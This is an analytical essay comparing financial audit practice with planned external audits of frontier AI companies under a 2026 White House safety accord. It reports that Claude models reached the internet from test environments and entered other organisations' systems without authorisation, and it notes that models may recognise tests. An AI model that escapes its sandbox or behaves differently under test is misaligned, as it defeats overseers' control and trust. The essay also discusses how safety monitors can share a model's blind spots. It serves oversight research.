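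The improvement is also hard to interpret because the platforms help set the criteria. In the report on the online retailer Zalando, the company is responsible for interpreting unclear legal requirements and developing any benchmarks it needs. The auditor can object, but the European Commission's definitions still allow a conclusion of "positive with comments" when the auditor includes remarks on the benchmarks. The public can see some of the benchmarks, however, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts them among the few useful disclosures in the first round of audits.

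### Controls and behaviour

KPMG found that the DSA auditors mostly used substantive tests, which examine results directly, or combined them with tests of controls. So accountants can examine what a system did as well as the procedures around it. The two kinds of test support different conclusions, which a buyer could easily confuse.

Suppose the CV-screening company tests each new version on 1,000 stored CVs from each group, and has a rule that a version may go live only if it selects group B at a rate at least 80% of group A's. The company released 12 versions last year. An auditor of controls would ask whether the rule is well designed and whether staff followed it, and might find that all 12 versions had passed and that a manager had approved each one. The company would then deserve a clean conclusion on this control.

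Some of the versions could still be unfair. If a version would select 20% of group A and 15% of group B in the long run, its true ratio is 0.75, but it would pass the test about a quarter of the time by chance. If the company may try again with fresh CVs after a failure, the chance of passing within three attempts is nearly 60%. A careful auditor would criticise that design, though noticing the problem takes some statistics. The stored CVs might also come from engineers while most employers use the software to hire nurses. An auditor who checked approvals would miss this unless they also questioned the choice of test data.

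An auditor of behaviour would instead count the software's selections, as in the earlier example. This count answers the question directly, but only for the applicants and software versions it covers. Good controls, by contrast, give some reason to expect similar results from the next version.

Which of the two kinds of engagement a company buys may depend on whether it develops or uses AI. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements on how a system functions are more likely at developers, while engagements at companies using AI may focus more on governance. This division is practical because developers have the model, but it leaves a gap when a well-made system works badly at a particular employer.

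### Changing models and liability

In 2025 Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, told the Financial Times that the profession was "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model. He thought none of the Big Four was ready to give "complete assurance". Models take in data and develop, he said, so they will not always react the same way in a given situation. An audit firm could also face large liabilities if a product it had assured did not work as expected. PwC launched its service the following month, but its formal assurance covered controls, so the launch did not contradict him.

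"Complete" is a higher standard than accountants set themselves elsewhere, since even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. Morgan's point about change is stronger, but it conflates two problems. The first is that many models give varied answers to the same question even though they stay fixed between releases. An auditor can deal with that by running the question many times and reporting a rate. The second is that a model may change after it is tested, and an auditor can learn little about the new version from more tests of the old one.

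Accountants have partial answers to this:

- The report can cover a period. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart suggest perhaps six months or a year, and Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024.
- The report can name the versions it covers. This works only if the company controls its releases, as PS 861 expects.
- The practitioner can test again. The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering includes quarterly retesting.

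Periodic tests and reports leave gaps. A company that releases a new version every month could put two untested versions into use between quarterly tests. A yearly report might mix results from a dozen versions, and its average could hide a bad month. The practitioner could report each version's results separately, but there would be fewer results for each version and a wider margin of error.

Narrow reports also reduce a firm's liability by limiting its conclusion to one version and one period, but those limits make the reports less useful to buyers. The harm from a faulty cancer-detection tool also differs in kind from an investor's loss, and a hospital's patients never agreed to the limits in the report. Insurers might take on some of the risk, and the Financial Times noted that some had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI. Cari Miller thinks insurers could increase demand for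 assurance by refusing to cover companies without it.

### Advice and assurance from one firm

Suppose a firm advises the CV-screening company to adopt the three-attempt test, and the company later hires the same firm to assure its controls. If the firm reported the flaw, it would be criticising its own advice and might lose a consulting client. These are the self-review and self-interest threats in the accountants' independence rules.

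PwC calls its assurance "distinct" from its advice, but it still has to judge case by case whether one client can buy both. Deloitte's combined service could also comply if its advice and its assurance went to different clients, or if the advice did not cover anything the firm later examined. According to Tech Policy Press, many of the accountancy firms in the DSA audits already had relationships with the platforms. Those relationships weaken the firms' independence in appearance, though they do not show that the firms' conclusions were biased.

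Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the same conflict in an opinion article about the outside assessors that AI companies had promised the White House. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. She argued that a firm deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is examining, and also if it accepts a narrow scope, because customers may mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality review. She also praises the AICPA and AIUC's joint offering without mentioning that Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1.

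Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a report but does not improve it. A strict ban on firms assuring clients they have advised would remove the conflict but would also shrink an already small pool of qualified firms. The alternative in the UK is often worse, because AI developers themselves supply most of what the market calls AI assurance, according to the Financial Times.

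## External auditors for frontier AI companies, and where the comparison fails

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised the White House that independent outsiders would check the safety controls on their most capable AI models. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the document was signed by President Trump, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The White House calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI.

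### The accord and its deadlines

Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
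2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking follows several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

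The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Critics wanted much more. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

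The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" for a meeting of its independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors themselves have no deadline for finishing their work. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

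An accountant would find the order of these dates odd. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner should establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting an engagement, but these companies may hire auditors a month before their standards are ready. An auditor who spent January helping to write the standards would face a self-review threat when auditing against them.

The auditor's job is also unclear. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether controls work. In December the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An accountant would recognise the September version as a test of controls. Monitoring safety would be a much bigger job, because the auditor would have to watch what the models do, possibly all the time.

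### The same layers in financial reporting

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have similar layers for their accounts, whether or not the accord's drafters had them in mind.

| Layer in the accord | Counterpart for company accounts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls over models | Controls over financial reporting | US law requires managers to assess their financial controls every year |
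| Internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit department | Internal auditors normally leave the repairs to managers, so that they do not end up checking their own work |
| External auditor or evaluator | Registered audit firm, which gives an opinion on the accounts and, at larger companies, on the controls | The accord has no qualification or registration for the auditor |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee of independent directors | The law makes the audit committee responsible for choosing the auditor and setting its pay |

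In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company's rule lets a model retake a failed safety test until it passes, that control works as intended whenever staff follow the rule. Accountants who give an opinion on financial controls must also judge whether the controls are well designed.

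Anyone can read the audit opinion in a listed company's annual report, but the accord sends its auditors' reports only to the board committee. Yet the declaration says the four layers will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as an unrepaired security flaw, but a company could still publish the auditor's conclusion and a summary of the work.

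### Criteria

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, writes these standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, recognises them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains this arrangement in *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on how to hold AI companies to their claims.

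Frontier AI has no settled counterpart to the standards used in financial audit. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation said in 2021 that audits without accepted standards resemble advice. One established standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, but a company can meet it and still release a model that behaves badly.

Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells AI audits, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the accountants' model never depended on established standards. ISAE 3000 also accepts suitable criteria written for a single engagement. He thinks the AI field is wasting time reinventing rules on independence and reporting, and should write criteria instead.

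Brown is right that people can write claims that an auditor can check. The accord's wording on hacking could become a claim that "between 1 January and 31 March, no model under test connected to a system outside the approved list". An auditor could check that against network logs, and a single unauthorised connection would make it false. It is much harder to write such a claim about alignment, because people haven't agreed on how to measure it.

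Audit results are also hard to compare when each company writes its own criteria. If one company's standard gives staff 24 hours to investigate a model that tries to leave its test environment, and another's gives them 30 days, both could receive clean reports. Brown saw something similar in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The accountants handled questions about procedures well, but criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, and the firms had to develop their own.

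The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which might eventually produce common criteria. The companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits. FASB is also a private body, but it is independent of the companies that use its standards, and the SEC may recognise a standard-setter only if it meets conditions set by law. This looks like the easiest gap between AI and financial audit to close, at least for claims about specific events.

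### Rare failures and the limits of testing

Even with better criteria, auditors would still have limited evidence about rare failures. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 independent requests for dangerous help, and the model refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

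In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. To show that a model fails no more than once in a million requests, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same 50 requests would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. The tests may not represent real use either, because models often identify requests as possible tests.

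Whether 1,000 failures in a million are material depends on what goes wrong. A chatbot that gives 1,000 people the wrong opening hours for a shop does little harm, but giving even one person usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen may be unacceptable. Accountants already consider the kind of error as well as its size, so an auditor could set a different tolerance for each kind of harm. But the worst harms would have the lowest tolerances and so need the most tests.

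The Accounting Today opinion article *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* makes the accountants' usual argument that auditors could examine an AI company's training objectives and evaluation criteria the way they examine a bank's controls over its transactions. A bank's auditors check whether those controls are reliable rather than examining each of its millions of daily transactions.

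The analogy with a bank is only partly convincing. There is a right way to record a bank transaction, which the auditor can usually establish from a contract or a payment record. Nobody can work out from a model's training objectives how it will answer every request, so good training procedures are weaker evidence of how the model will behave than good bookkeeping is of accurate accounts.

Some controls do help a great deal, though. Suppose the company also runs a separate monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and the auditor feeds it 300 dangerous answers. If it blocks them all, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share it misses. With the model failing at most 0.1% of the time and the monitor missing at most 1% of those failures, about 10 dangerous answers per million requests would get through. The auditor would have needed about 300,000 tests to support that figure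 from the model alone, and here used 3,300. (Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower, but at least 90%, since either limit could be wrong.)

This calculation assumes that the monitor catches the model's real failures as often as it caught the auditor's examples. If the requests that fool the model also produce answers that fool the monitor, the number could rise back towards 1,000. An auditor would need people who know how to attack AI systems to look for such shared weaknesses.

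An auditor also needs access to records, and which records depends on the claim. The network logs would be enough for the claim about unauthorised connections. The Accounting Today article therefore goes too far in arguing that an accountant would have to decline to give a conclusion without seeing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), its training data and the reward models that score its answers during training. AI companies keep these secret, as the article points out, but a company can show an auditor confidential material that it shows nobody else, as it does with payroll records. However, the accord gives the auditor no right to see anything in particular.

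### Who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor

At a US listed company, the audit committee chooses the auditor and agrees on the fee, which the company pays. State boards license accountants, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor and will presumably pay the fee. The accord does not name anyone to license auditors or inspect their work.

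The CDEI warned in 2021 about selective commissioning, in which a company buys assurance only where it expects a good result. The accord limits this a little by listing areas the controls must cover. But a company could still ask for a thorough audit of its strongest controls and a quick look at the others.

In November 2026, Schellman's chief executive, Desai, similarly objected that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm would probably benefit from a rule that only accredited firms could do the work, but the omissions she describes are real. She also wants the requirements to remain affordable for smaller developers.

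Three days later Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, made a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argued that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. He also has a commercial interest, but his argument is plausible. If customers cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, they will buy the superficial one because it is cheaper and less likely to find problems.

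Desai's hardest case is an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability that the company disputes. A company listed in the US that dismisses its auditor has to announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, which makes it awkward to drop one who finds problems. A company that signed the accord has no such duty, so it could replace its evaluator after a bad report and the public might never know.

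Defenders of the accord can fairly point out that clients pay for financial audits too. If payment alone ruined an auditor's judgement, company accounts would be worthless. The accountants' model also doesn't require the client to hire the auditor. Brown notes that under ISAE 3000 a regulator may commission the work. A government could choose the auditors and charge the companies for them, which would largely remove the problem of selective commissioning.

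Letting clients pay their auditors is tolerable in financial audit because others oversee the auditors. According to NTIA, the PCAOB sets auditing standards, investigates misconduct and imposes penalties, and the SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. When NTIA asked the public for ideas about AI, one suggestion was a similar board to train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another was that listed companies working with AI should assess their controls over AI risks every year and have auditors attest to that assessment. NTIA presented both as possibilities to explore.

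A board like this would need legal backing. The PCAOB can discipline firms because listed companies must have audits and only registered firms may do them. If a voluntary board struck off an AI auditor, a company could keep using it. Some American states are considering a legal basis. In April 2026, Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether the state could set up a framework for organisations that verify AI models.

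Oversight boards do not prevent every failure either. BF Borgers was a PCAOB-registered firm with hundreds of listed clients. In May 2024 the SEC charged it with fraud for claiming that its work met PCAOB standards when much of it did not. The failures affected more than 1,500 company filings, and the firm had fabricated records of required work it had not done. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop doing such work permanently. PCAOB oversight had failed to stop them for years, but once regulators acted, they could put the firm out of the business, a power nobody has over the auditors that AI companies are about to hire.

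### AVERI's graded audits

The most detailed proposal for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a process in which outsiders rigorously check a company's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to information the company does not publish.

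AVERI proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, roughly like the best outside testing that companies already allow. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. The fourth is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and AVERI thinks it could support international treaties. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

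These levels do not correspond to limited and reasonable assurance. The accountants' levels concern only the remaining risk of a wrong conclusion, while AVERI's also cover how much of the company the auditors examine, what they can see and how long they stay. An auditor at AVERI's first level could give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as the one about unauthorised connections, if the logs were good enough. An auditor at the second level might be able to give only limited assurance on a broad claim about alignment.

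AVERI's top level is also more ambitious than reasonable assurance. Financial auditors have to stay alert to fraud, but their standards accept that managers who collude and forge documents may still fool a competent auditor. AVERI wants its top level to withstand this kind of deception, and nobody yet knows how to achieve that for a frontier AI company.

A report could usefully give both grades, since a reader needs to know how much the auditors saw and how sure they are. The accord requires neither grade, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an evaluator for a few weeks of testing that falls short of even AVERI's first level.
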